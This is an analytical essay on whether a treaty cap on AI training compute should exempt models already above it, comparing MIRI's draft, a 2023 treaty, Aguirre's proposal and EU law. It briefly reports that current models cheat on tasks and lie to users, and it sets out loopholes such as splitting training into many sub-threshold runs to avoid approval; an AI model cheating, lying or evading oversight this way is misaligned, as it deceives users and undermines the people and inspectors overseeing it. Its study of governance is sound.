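# Should a cap on AI training compute apply only to future models?

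## What a training-compute cap limits, and the dispute over models already above it

A training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Some researchers and campaigners want to write such a cap into an international treaty. They want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft by Miotti and Wasil, made the cap the treaty's main provision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American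 research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were already over that threshold in mid-2025. A ban on training new models above it does not settle what happens to existing ones. Drafters can let those models stay in use or require their withdrawal, and a supporter of the cap could favour either option.

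### Training, inference and FLOP

Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that make up a current AI model. A computer feeds the model an example, measures how far off its prediction was, adjusts the parameters slightly, then repeats this with the next example. These steps require multiplications and additions, which engineers count as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole process.

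Total training compute is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI data centres that runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, performing 10^24 FLOP in a week would take about 5,300 chips. In practice it would take more, because chips do not run at full speed throughout.

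Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training, the first and largest run, teaches it general patterns from a huge, varied body of data. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But they also cited estimates that post-training enhancements could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It therefore matters which operations a cap covers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and nobody could keep re-measuring its compute. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises the model's parameters, and they set a separate, lower limit for post-training.

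Running a trained model to produce an answer or an action is called inference, and it does not change the model's parameters. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular model produces so many that its inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. None of this inference compute counts towards a training-compute cap. Improving the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps, does not count either, because adding a tool does not change the parameters.

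### Why the limit is on compute

The drafters are worried about capability and use compute as a proxy for it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that limits on capability would be better, but nobody can know what a model can do until it exists, and if it turns out to be dangerous, that may be too late. A developer can, however, calculate the FLOP for a run in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data, and has every reason to, because large runs cost millions of dollars. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards from records of chip use, without seeing the data or the design.

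Using training compute as a stand-in for risk depends on three correlations: more compute goes with lower loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors), lower loss with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but capability rises less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an example from the development of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the score jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring method, and they may be right, but someone who had tested only the smaller versions would not have predicted this one.

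Training compute can also understate how dangerous a model is. Researchers had MegaSyn, a specialised drug-design tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A cap aimed at large general-purpose models may not cover such a tool.

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and recommend it as a first filter to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely. A cap, by contrast, bans all training above the limit, regardless of what a closer examination might have found. MIRI accepts the crudeness because it sees no better measure that a government could enforce in advance.

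Two features of this stand-in shape the dispute over existing models. First, drafters rely on compute because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Once a model exists, it can be tested, so its FLOP count is no longer the only evidence about it. The tests are imperfect, though, and it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. Second, a FLOP count is a fact about a model's past, so it does not change when the owner adds safeguards or restricts the model's users.

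Other kinds of limit would raise the question of existing models differently. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would restrict the share of its compute that an AI company uses to improve capabilities, which the company can change from month to month. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on 30 November 2026 for limits on how far the intelligence of superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities. Such a limit could apply to a system regardless of when its developer trained it.

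### One model under a cap of 10^24 FLOP

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, reports suggested caps of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, among others. MIRI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the lower of those two caps. DeepSeek published R1's parameters in January 2025, making it an open-weight model, which anybody can copy and run.

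The cap would bar everyone, including DeepSeek, from training R1 again. A university that spent a little over a million dollars on compute could violate it. But the copies of R1 that people downloaded before the treaty would still be on their machines and would work as well as before.

R1 would be an above-cap model because its developer trained it before the cap took effect, using more FLOP than the cap allows. The treaty could exempt existing models, in which case R1 would stay in use although no one could train a new model with that much compute. It could instead require existing above-cap models to be withdrawn. If a company runs a model only on its own computers, withdrawal means closing access, but for an open-weight model it means forbidding people to possess copies, which is much harder to enforce. Either way, the treaty needs a cut-off date to separate existing models from new ones,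 and a developer who learns the date early has a reason to finish one more large run before then.

Scher and colleagues exempt existing models, partly because developers have already released the parameters of many above-cap models and no government could stop people from using them. This reason holds for R1, but not for models whose parameters have never left the developer's computers, which the MIRI draft also exempts. Exempting those models therefore needs a further defence.

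R1 is also a mild case. By 2025 about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The cap is deliberately set far below the strongest models because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, a situation MIRI compares to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, also lowers the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty takes effect will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. But if existing models are exempt from such a low cap, a newcomer could break the rule by training a model weaker than the ones everybody else is already using.

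### The argument for the exemption

MIRI's reasons do not come in the form of a proof, but one can set them out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of the cap is to prevent the creation of unknown, more capable systems.
2. Existing models are known, and the risk of leaving them in use is tolerable.
3. Leaving them in use does not bring the next jump in capability nearer.

Therefore the cap can serve its purpose while above-cap models stay in use.

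Premise 1 is a claim about the cap's purpose, which can be checked against the proposals. Scher and colleagues say they want to halt dangerous advances and keep current, safe applications available. The idea predates their draft. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, and its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this did not imply a ban on systems already on the market. But some people may want a cap for other reasons. MIRI mentions people who worry about job losses, for whom even a slight improvement on current models might matter. They may well object to current models too, and premise 1 gives them no reason to exempt those models. The premise also depends on how much a limit on FLOP would slow the arrival of more capable systems, which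 measurements of the relation between compute, methods and capability can help estimate.

The second premise is that people know what existing models can do and can live with the risk. MIRI wrote in late 2025 that the frontier models of the time "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", referring to catastrophe on the largest scale. The campaign group PauseAI also says it does not regard current models as an existential threat. Both judgments concern the models that existed at the time, but the exemption would cover whichever models exist on the cut-off date, so the premise may be true for one date and false for a later one. Evidence about whether it is true includes capability tests and the record of what models have done in ordinary use, including harm that their developers did not foresee.

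Premise 3 is the most open to experiment. People can improve an existing model through post-training or a better harness, without a new pre-training run. They can use it for distillation, which means training another, usually weaker, model on its outputs. They can also use it for AI research, which might speed up algorithmic progress and so reduce what the cap achieves. Each of these uses might bring the next jump nearer, and researchers can measure by how much. Some designs would close part of the gap through hardware. Mint's opinion article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes replacing today's AI chips with chips that can run approved models but cannot practically train new frontier ones. That would obstruct further training, but people could still use an approved model for research.

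Scher and colleagues defend the exemption, but they write that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a trained model could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, or if it could automate a substantial part of AI development. The first condition would make premise 2 false, and the second would make premise 3 false. So a critic who believes that some existing model meets either condition can accept MIRI's reasoning and disagree only about what that model can do.

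### Two objections

The objections that follow are reconstructions and do not come from any single critic. One concerns time:

4. The cap may stay in force for decades, and the exemption lasts as long as the cap does.
5. Above-cap models are dangerous at their present level, or will become so as people find new uses for them.
6. Once companies and governments depend on these models, nobody will manage to withdraw them.

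Therefore the exemption turns a dangerous level of capability into a permanent baseline.

Premise 5 contradicts premise 2, and the same evidence bears on both. But someone could accept the risk from existing models for a year and not for thirty, so the length of the exemption also matters. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose might have to last for decades. Whether premise 4 is true of a given treaty depends on its text, especially on whether the exemption has an end date or a review procedure. Premise 6 is a prediction about politics, and the best evidence for or against it comes from earlier limits on weapons, equipment and industrial plants, where governments exempted what already existed and later tried to remove it.

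The other objection is about belief:

7. A cap holds only while states and developers expect the others to keep to it.
8. An exemption spares the strongest models, and with them the states and companies that had gone furthest by the cut-off date.
9. Those who have to hold back will conclude that the rule gives way to whoever is ahead, and will expect it to give way again.

Therefore the exemption weakens the cap itself.

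According to this objection, exempting existing models would lead fewer parties to take the cap seriously, even if premises 1 to 3 are true and those models are harmless and bring no danger closer. Tests on models cannot settle whether that is right. Premise 8 can be partly checked by comparing the models above the cap with those below it and seeing who owns them. For premises 7 and 9, the evidence has to come from how states and companies behaved under past agreements, both those that exempted existing stocks and those that did not. Scher and colleagues cite an agreement without such an exemption, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. It required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

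## How treaty drafts and laws treat models that already exist

Whether a cap applies to existing models depends mostly on which activities it forbids. If it forbids only training, the owner of a model trained last year has broken no rule and can keep running it, but if it also forbids possession and use, the owner has to give the model up. Proposals made since 2023 include both kinds of rule, and some authors seem not to have decided which they wanted.

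In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause only on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", so GPT-4 itself could stay in use. It gave no figure in FLOP. That same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in TIME magazine that this was too little. He wanted a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use for training, which governments would lower as training methods improved. Even a falling ceiling on training does not restrict finished models, however. If it were lowered from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, repeating a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would become illegal, but the model from the original run would stay legal.

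### A ban on possession and use

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also from 2023, uses much broader wording. Under Article II, each state undertakes to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. On its face, this outlaws every model above the cap, so governments would have to forbid people from keeping even a downloaded copy of R1. The treaty has no exemption for older models and no grace period, apart from a 60-day wait before it enters into force.

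The drafters may not have meant this. The abstract describes the cap as a ban on developing AI systems, and the summary of Article II at the front of the treaty mentions neither possession nor use. The enforcement provisions also fit a ban on development better. States report their large concentrations of hardware, and the checks are meant to establish that nobody is using it to develop AI above the threshold. The only measure aimed at a finished model is in Article IV, under which a state's emergency plan might include withdrawing access to the model's API, the interface through which customers' software sends it requests. That would work for a model on a company's own computers, but not for R1. Still, in a legal dispute the wording of Article II would presumably count for more than the summary.

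If states did apply the ban as written, they would have trouble finding the copies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden computing facility can be before inspectors lose track of it, with size measured in H100s, an NVIDIA chip newer than the A100. Facilities with 10,000 of these chips are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody tries to hide them. Below that, detection gets much harder, and a hundred fit in a shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. These figures are for facilities that might train a forbidden model, and running a downloaded one for private use takes far less hardware.

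A ban on possession also means that lowering the threshold can outlaw models that were legal when they were trained. Under Article III, the states review the threshold at least once a year, and the drafters expect it to fall because of algorithmic progress. If the first review lowered it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, a university that had lawfully trained a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP six months earlier would have to delete it. If the treaty banned only training, the university could keep the model but could not train another with that much compute.

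On the other hand, the ban removes the incentive to rush to finish large training runs before the treaty takes effect, because the resulting models would become illegal as soon as it did. Drafters who exempt existing models have to discourage that rush some other way.

A smaller difficulty is that the treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored with 32 binary digits. Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and the treaty has no rule for converting these, so a company could argue that it trained its model with few FLOP as the treaty defines them. Scher and colleagues address this by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

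### The exemption in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set the same limit of 10^24 FLOP, but R1 would stay in use under their agreement. It has no article that exempts existing models and sets conditions for them. Those models remain legal by default, because Article IV bans training runs above the limit and no other article bans running models from earlier runs. The drafters state this intention only in the commentary. Besides the point about published parameters, they write there that running "(extant versions of) ChatGPT" is a legitimate use of AI chips.

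The exemption has no clause of its own, so it has no end date. The agreement lasts indefinitely. Its members hold a review conference every three years and could discuss old models there, but they are not required to.

The agreement also gives no one clear authority to test these models. Article XIII allows the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement from day to day, to demand evaluations of models "created via declared training or post-training within the limits of Article IV". That does not cover a model that its owner finished before the agreement and has not trained since. In their notes to the article, Scher and colleagues mention that someone might discover a new way of prompting that makes an old AI perform much better on a critical test. As the article stands, though, the agency could demand tests of a new model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP but not of the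 strongest model already in use.

The emergency powers of the agency's head would not directly stop anyone from running an existing model that turned out to be dangerous. They cover the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research, and they last thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, extends them. Article I bans the deployment of superintelligence, whenever it was trained, but the draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model could do a great deal of harm without meeting that definition. The agency might try to add the use of a particular model to the list of "dangerous AI activities", which Article II allows it to expand on, but either the United States or China could veto this. A formal amendment would need the consent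 of both.

Some provisions could interrupt the use of an exempt model for reasons unrelated to the model. Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips there are doing, the operator must switch them off, which also stops any service running on them.

States that leave the agreement lose much more. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the other members ensure that it will be unable to deploy "dangerous AI systems", which under Article XV include systems above the agreement's thresholds. It must also hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. So a former member may not offer R1 to millions of users, though members may continue to do so. This fits the drafters' wish to encourage states to join and deter them from leaving. But "dangerous" is an awkward word here, since in the abstract the drafters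 describe as safe the current applications that the agreement preserves.

The cut-off date is the day the agreement enters into force, and developers could anticipate it. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch what they call a hypothetical scenario, in which governments might reach the agreement in stages: first declarations and shared information, then advance notice of large training runs, then negotiations over the ban and trials of the inspection methods. In that case, companies could go on training for years while diplomats discussed the limit, and every model they finished before the agreement entered into force would be exempt. Governments would learn from the advance notice that a developer was hurrying to complete a run, but the notice would not give them grounds to forbid it.

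Proving a model's age is also a problem. Article V gives states 120 days to submit a register of their large chip clusters, with serial numbers where possible, but no article requires a register of models. A company could train an above-cap model in secret, put it into service later, and claim to have finished it before the cut-off date. Without a list of models from that date, inspectors would have to reconstruct the history from records of chip use, which may not go back far enough. The agreement doesn't require developers to publish or hand over their old models, and a register wouldn't need that either. If developers deposited a digital fingerprint of each parameter file on the cut-off date, inspectors could later check whether a file was the same one.

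### Further training of an existing model

Owners of exempt models may also keep training them, within limits. Article II expands the ordinary definition of post-training to include any training of an AI created before the agreement. Article IV caps each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Above 10^22 FLOP, the developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility and may use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Experiments would be needed to determine how much an owner could gain from 10^23 FLOP.

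The added sentence seems to limit further training of models that are unfinished at the cut-off date. Suppose a company has spent 5 × 10^25 FLOP on such a model by then. It might claim that any further training is a new pre-training run, with a fresh allowance of 10^24 FLOP. But if the unfinished model counts as an AI created before the agreement, as it seems to, the company can add only 10^23 FLOP per run. The sentence also restricts small old models, perhaps unintentionally. The owner of a modest model from 2023 may train it further with at most 10^23 FLOP at a time, but could apply to train a new and larger model from scratch with ten times as much.

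Because the limit is a fixed number, it is a smaller share of the original training compute for larger models. It is about 2.5% for R1 and 0.1% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The latter is well under the 1% that Heim and Koessler gave as the usual share for fine-tuning.

The limit applies to "any post-training run", and no clause adds successive runs together. A company that wanted to give an old model another 10^24 FLOP could apply for ten runs of 10^23, each of which the inspectors would have to approve. It could also carry out a hundred runs of slightly less than 10^22, each continuing from the last, without any approval. The drafters estimate that one such run takes about a week on 16 H100s, the most that may remain outside the declared facilities, so the hundred would take about two years. A large data centre could do it much faster, but inspectors would be watching how the chips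 are used.

Those inspectors could argue that a hundred instalments of one plan are a single training run, because Article II defines a run as "any computational process" that optimises an AI's parameters. Article VIII, which restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, would help them less, because stopping and restarting a run requires no research. Article V forbids states to break up clusters or rotate chips among sites to escape monitoring, so the lack of a similar rule for splitting up training is surprising. The treaty could close this gap by applying the limit to the total training a model receives after the cut-off date.

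Another version of the draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. This version's *Article IV* sets the same two limits for each run but makes approval easier to get. If the agency has not replied within thirty days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has given notice that it needs longer. A developer who split one large job into many medium-sized applications might therefore get some through merely because the agency was busy. The later requirement of written approval from both countries' inspectors would at least prevent that.

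The order in which MIRI wrote the two texts matters little here, because a negotiator could use either as a model. Only the text that requires written approval makes ten successive runs as visible as they should be.

### Counting the base model and the teacher

A different way of counting would add up successive runs automatically. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a Future of Life Institute essay, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training. A model's training compute would include all computation that could have made a difference to the finished model, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI produced some of the data, the compute that went into that AI would count too, and so on backwards, stopping only where a human has significantly changed the material.

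A fine-tuned model's total is therefore the compute used to train the original model plus the compute used for fine-tuning. A distilled model's total includes its teacher's compute. Discarded attempts do not count if people chose which model to keep.

The two methods give very different totals for models built from R1. Suppose a company fine-tunes R1 with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, only that figure counts toward the post-training limit, and it is well below the limit. Aguirre's method includes the compute used to train R1, which brings the total to 4.05 × 10^24 FLOP. Or suppose the company uses 10^22 FLOP to train a small new model on R1's answers. The new model would count as 10^22 FLOP under the MIRI draft, which again leaves out R1's training compute, but as more than 4 × 10^24 under Aguirre's method, over four hundred times as much.

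Neither of these models is close to a cap of 10^27 FLOP. But if drafters combined this method with MIRI's lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could fine-tune R1 or distil it into a smaller model, because every derivative would start above the threshold. R1 itself could remain in use if the drafters exempted it. A government that wants to prevent changes to existing models without withdrawing them could therefore largely do so through its accounting rules.

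The rule would be hard to apply because developers train on text from the web, some of which older models wrote. Under a strict reading, a new model's total would include the compute of every model whose unedited output appeared in its training data, and no developer knows which pages contain such output. Aguirre offers approximations. For a network trained on human-created data, he would accept the figure that developers customarily report. That helps only if someone can tell how much of the data people wrote.

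The essay's *Appendixes* differ on models that are already above 10^27 FLOP. One describes how the United States might begin, with a request that companies stop "any new AI training runs" that might exceed the cap. This would not affect older models. Another sets out tiers of risk and prohibits both training and deployment in the highest tier until an international agreement lifts the cap, with no exception for older models. Perhaps Aguirre intends the tiers for a later stage than the pause. It is also unclear which models belong in the highest tier, because the entry reads "Any model that also exceeds" the cap. The word "also" may mean that a model must first qualify for the tier below, which is for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

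In the lower tiers, neither a model's age nor its FLOP count matters. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in the other two respects. This puts it in a tier with no special requirements for training, though a regulator might demand a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before a company deploys the model for certain uses. A new model with the same abilities would be treated the same way. Unlike a rule based only on training compute, this approach makes use of the fact that finished models can be examined.

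Aguirre also limits the speed at which an AI may run to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit applies to old and new models alike, because it concerns what the computers are doing now. It would not affect ordinary users of an exempt model, but it would stop a company from using an enormous data centre to run a single system.

### How many models each limit affects

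Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four specify a limit on training compute. MIRI's is the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets its limit at 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan by Miotti and colleagues, sets a limit of 10^27 FLOP and requires licences from 10^25 upwards. Miotti's 2023 treaty had set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however few FLOP they take, and it limits running speed to a tenth of what Aguirre would allow.

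Koopmanschap and Barten were interested in whether governments could enforce these limits, and they did not compare the rules for existing models. The table therefore doesn't show how Al Ramiah and colleagues would treat existing models, and it gives only the rule on modifications for *A Narrow Path*.

| Proposal | Limit on training (FLOP) | Rule for existing models | Known models above the limit |
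|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letter | No figure; "more powerful than GPT-4" | May stay in use | No figure to count against |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24 | Ban on possession and use | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | May stay in use; further training up to 10^23 per run | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not compared | About 30 in 2025 |
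| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 | Licence for modifications that increase capability | Unknown |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Pause covers new runs only; risk tiers bar deployment | Unknown |

The count for 10^24 comes from the notes to the MIRI draft, and the figure of about 30 for 10^25 comes from MIRI's separate *Summary*. Both are more than a year old. Too little is known to give a count for 10^27. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that only some models have confident estimates of their training compute, because developers do not publish the data, and the leading models of 2026 have no published estimates. A limit that high may therefore affect a few existing models or none. Negotiators could not tell which unless companies disclosed their models' training compute, and a company that expected its model to be withdrawn would have little reason to do so.

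### A deadline in European law

The European Union's AI Act does not cap training compute, but it lets older models stay on the market and gives their developers extra time to comply with its rules. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), as passed in 2024, developers whose models were on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to meet the same duties.

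Treaty drafters could not simply copy this into a compute cap. A developer can write missing documents or add safeguards by a deadline, but cannot lower a finished model's FLOP count. If the only requirement is to be below 10^24 FLOP, a two-year deadline would only delay the withdrawal of models above the cap. A deadline would make more sense for duties that the owner of an exempt model can fulfil. The MIRI draft could, for instance, let above-cap models stay in use if their owners register them by a certain date and submit them to the tests that Article XIII now requires only for newer models.

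## The argument that a cap on future training can leave present models in use

Registering and testing old models only makes sense if their owners may go on using them. MIRI makes the case for allowing this partly in its post on thresholds and partly in the report by Scher and colleagues. It argues for limiting compute in advance because nobody can test a model before it exists, and a dangerous one may be impossible to contain afterwards. To leave existing models in use, MIRI also needs to claim that people can examine these models, unlike future ones, and that what they have found so far does not justify withdrawing them. Someone could accept everything MIRI writes about future models and still reject both of these claims.

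### Forecasts before training, tests afterwards

Developers can predict how far the loss will fall in a large training run by fitting formulas called scaling laws to a series of smaller runs. MIRI explains why these predictions don't give negotiators a safe number. Loss means little by itself, so someone has to connect it to scores on a benchmark (a standard test) and then show that the scores match what people can do with the model in practice, which is notoriously hard. The formulas also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks better predictions might become possible if a treaty held both fixed for a while.

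For now the cap is, in MIRI's word, a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement. It is also a gamble that 10^22 FLOP, the most anyone may use without approval, is too little even for someone who has secretly found better methods.

No such forecast is needed for R1, because anyone can download it and test whether it can do a given task. The reason for stopping a training run in advance therefore does not justify withdrawing R1.

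This shows that people could find out what an existing model can do, but not that they have. A company may understand a model on its own computers well while outsiders hardly understand it, so the argument is weaker because the MIRI draft includes no power to test old models.

### Why the cap is below existing models

Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 10^24 FLOP because it is below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms and leaves a buffer in case the algorithms improve. R1 exceeds the threshold, but exempting it does not necessarily mean tolerating a dangerous model.

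Some of that buffer will be gone before the treaty takes effect. MIRI imagines this happening one to two years after its post, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap on the treaty's first day would match one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the post, about the scale of R1. More recent estimates are higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the treaty draft.

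This also explains why the treaty can leave R1 in use and still forbid someone else to spend the same compute on a new model. The new developer might use better methods and produce a much stronger model. It explains less well why nobody may repeat the original R1 run exactly, since the result would presumably be about as capable as R1. If exact repeats were allowed, somebody would have to confirm that the developer had changed nothing that mattered, which would be difficult. Scher and colleagues' draft does let the agency authorise runs above the cap for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, and for others that its head considers safe. An exact repeat might qualify, though either the United States or China could veto it.

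One reader of the proposal thought the safety of existing models justified looser limits. The largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so the reader argued that the treaty should allow any training that would fall short of those runs even with better methods. The reader applied this argument to the number of chips that may stay unmonitored. Sixteen H100s would need nearly 2,000 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if methods became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years, which the reader considered safe enough. Applied to the cap itself, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times MIRI's.

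The drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the gap between 5 × 10^26 and 10^24, and pointed to MIRI's reasons for the lower figure. Those reasons seem to me to answer at least part of the argument.

The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about the models people have already trained, but it does not show how much further a developer could go before one happened. If the danger began just above the largest existing run, a tenfold allowance for better methods would last about two years if methods improved threefold a year, and about seven months if they improved sixtyfold a year, unless the treaty's restrictions on research slowed that improvement.

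Still, the reader's approach has the advantage that the treaty would need no exemption, because a cap as high as the largest run to date would leave no existing model above it. The treaty needs an exemption only because MIRI wants a margin, and a wider margin means exempting more models. MIRI's margin is wide by the standards of current law. Commenters on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP and that California's frontier model law, SB 53, uses 10^26. One of them expected politicians to object that 10^24 was far outside anything regulators had considered. MIRI answered that it had focused on the safety analysis.

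Another commenter worried that the cap might be much too high, because a superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter concluded that the plan should not depend on enforcing one. If the commenter's guess is right, how the cap treats R1 hardly matters, because a cap on training compute would fail anyway.

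### The claim that existing models are not dangerous

MIRI gives two grounds for exempting current models. The first, that published parameters cannot be recalled, applies only to open-weight models. The second, that current models are not yet dangerous, would justify exempting all of them if true.

In their notes on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues made a cautious claim about one kind of danger. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. Barnett's post on thresholds makes a stronger and broader claim. In August 2026, he wrote that a treaty of this kind would permit inference on existing systems because they "are not catastrophically dangerous". He counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to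 develop a system that can, or could be modified to do either. Barnett does not go through the models of 2026 to show that none of them fits this definition, although he warns that companies could soon build one that does.

MIRI is confident about existing models because it thinks they are too weak to do the worst things, not because it thinks they behave well. Scher and colleagues write that users can easily get round the safeguards of current models, and that the models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They conclude that present training methods do not produce agents that people could trust with the capacity to disempower humanity. If someone found a way to make an old model much more capable, the case for leaving it in use would no longer hold, even if its behaviour had not changed.

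It is also unclear how far current models are from that point. MIRI writes that they "might be close to some of the dangerous capabilities we care about". It notes that companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and that there was anecdotal evidence of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies. It thought AIs might plausibly carry out frontier research on their own within a couple of years. A model can be close to dangerous without being dangerous yet, but telling the difference requires good measurement.

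MIRI does not think present evaluations measure models well, because the results may not carry over to real use, testers may fail to get the best out of a model, and the tests neglect wider interactions with AI systems. For instance, a model might fail a hacking test and pass it a year later with a better harness. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own. That is one of the abilities that would matter most for the exemption.

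So the contrast between unknown future models and known present ones is a matter of degree. Many people have used existing models for many purposes, so an ability that testers missed has had some chance to appear. No test can give a planned model this advantage. But the advantage is much smaller for a model released a month before the cut-off date, and there is almost no advantage for one that its developer has kept for internal use. A treaty that relied on this kind of evidence would have to consider how long a model had been in use and by how many people, whereas the MIRI draft's only criterion is whether the developer trained the model before the agreement.

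MIRI also treats uncertainty about new models as a reason to stop, but apparently accepts continued use of old models despite similar uncertainty. The best defence of this is probably that withdrawing old models would take away something people use every day, while a ban on new ones withholds something nobody has yet. Barnett makes a version of this point when he writes that continued inference would reduce the material and political burden of restraint. This is a fair consideration, but it would apply equally to a popular model that was dangerous, so it can't replace evidence that a model is safe enough.

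### Published parameters and company servers

One reason to exempt existing models is that nobody can recall published parameters, which is true whether or not the models are safe. But this reason doesn't cover closed models, which customers reach only through a company's servers. Drafters who relied on it alone would exempt open-weight models and require companies to withdraw closed ones. That would be an odd result, because it would reward developers for publishing their parameters before the cut-off date and punish those who had kept control of theirs.

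Barnett's paper gives a weaker, practical argument that does apply to closed models. Other parties can easily check that a developer has closed a service, but not that it has destroyed the model behind it. According to Barnett, the parameters of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers save many intermediate versions during training and spread copies over many chips. A developer who wanted to keep a copy could extract one from secure hardware far more easily than an outsider could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, since rival states would have no way of knowing that a developer had deleted everything, even if it had.

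How much it matters that deletion can't be proved depends on what the treaty is meant to stop. A company with a hidden copy could hardly sell access to millions of customers undetected, so withdrawing a model would still end ordinary commercial use, though not secret use by the company or its government. Secret use of a harmless model is no great worry, but it may be the main worry if the model could design weapons or do AI research. In that case, a treaty that only closed the public service would remove the users who were easiest to watch. The impossibility of proving deletion is therefore a poor reason to leave a closed model on sale, but a much better reason to prevent anyone from training a dangerous one, which is how Barnett uses it.

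The exemption for closed models depends mainly on the claim that they are not dangerous, with some support from the burden of withdrawing them. Closed models may include the strongest in existence, for which that claim is hardest to establish.

### When a treaty would have to control inference

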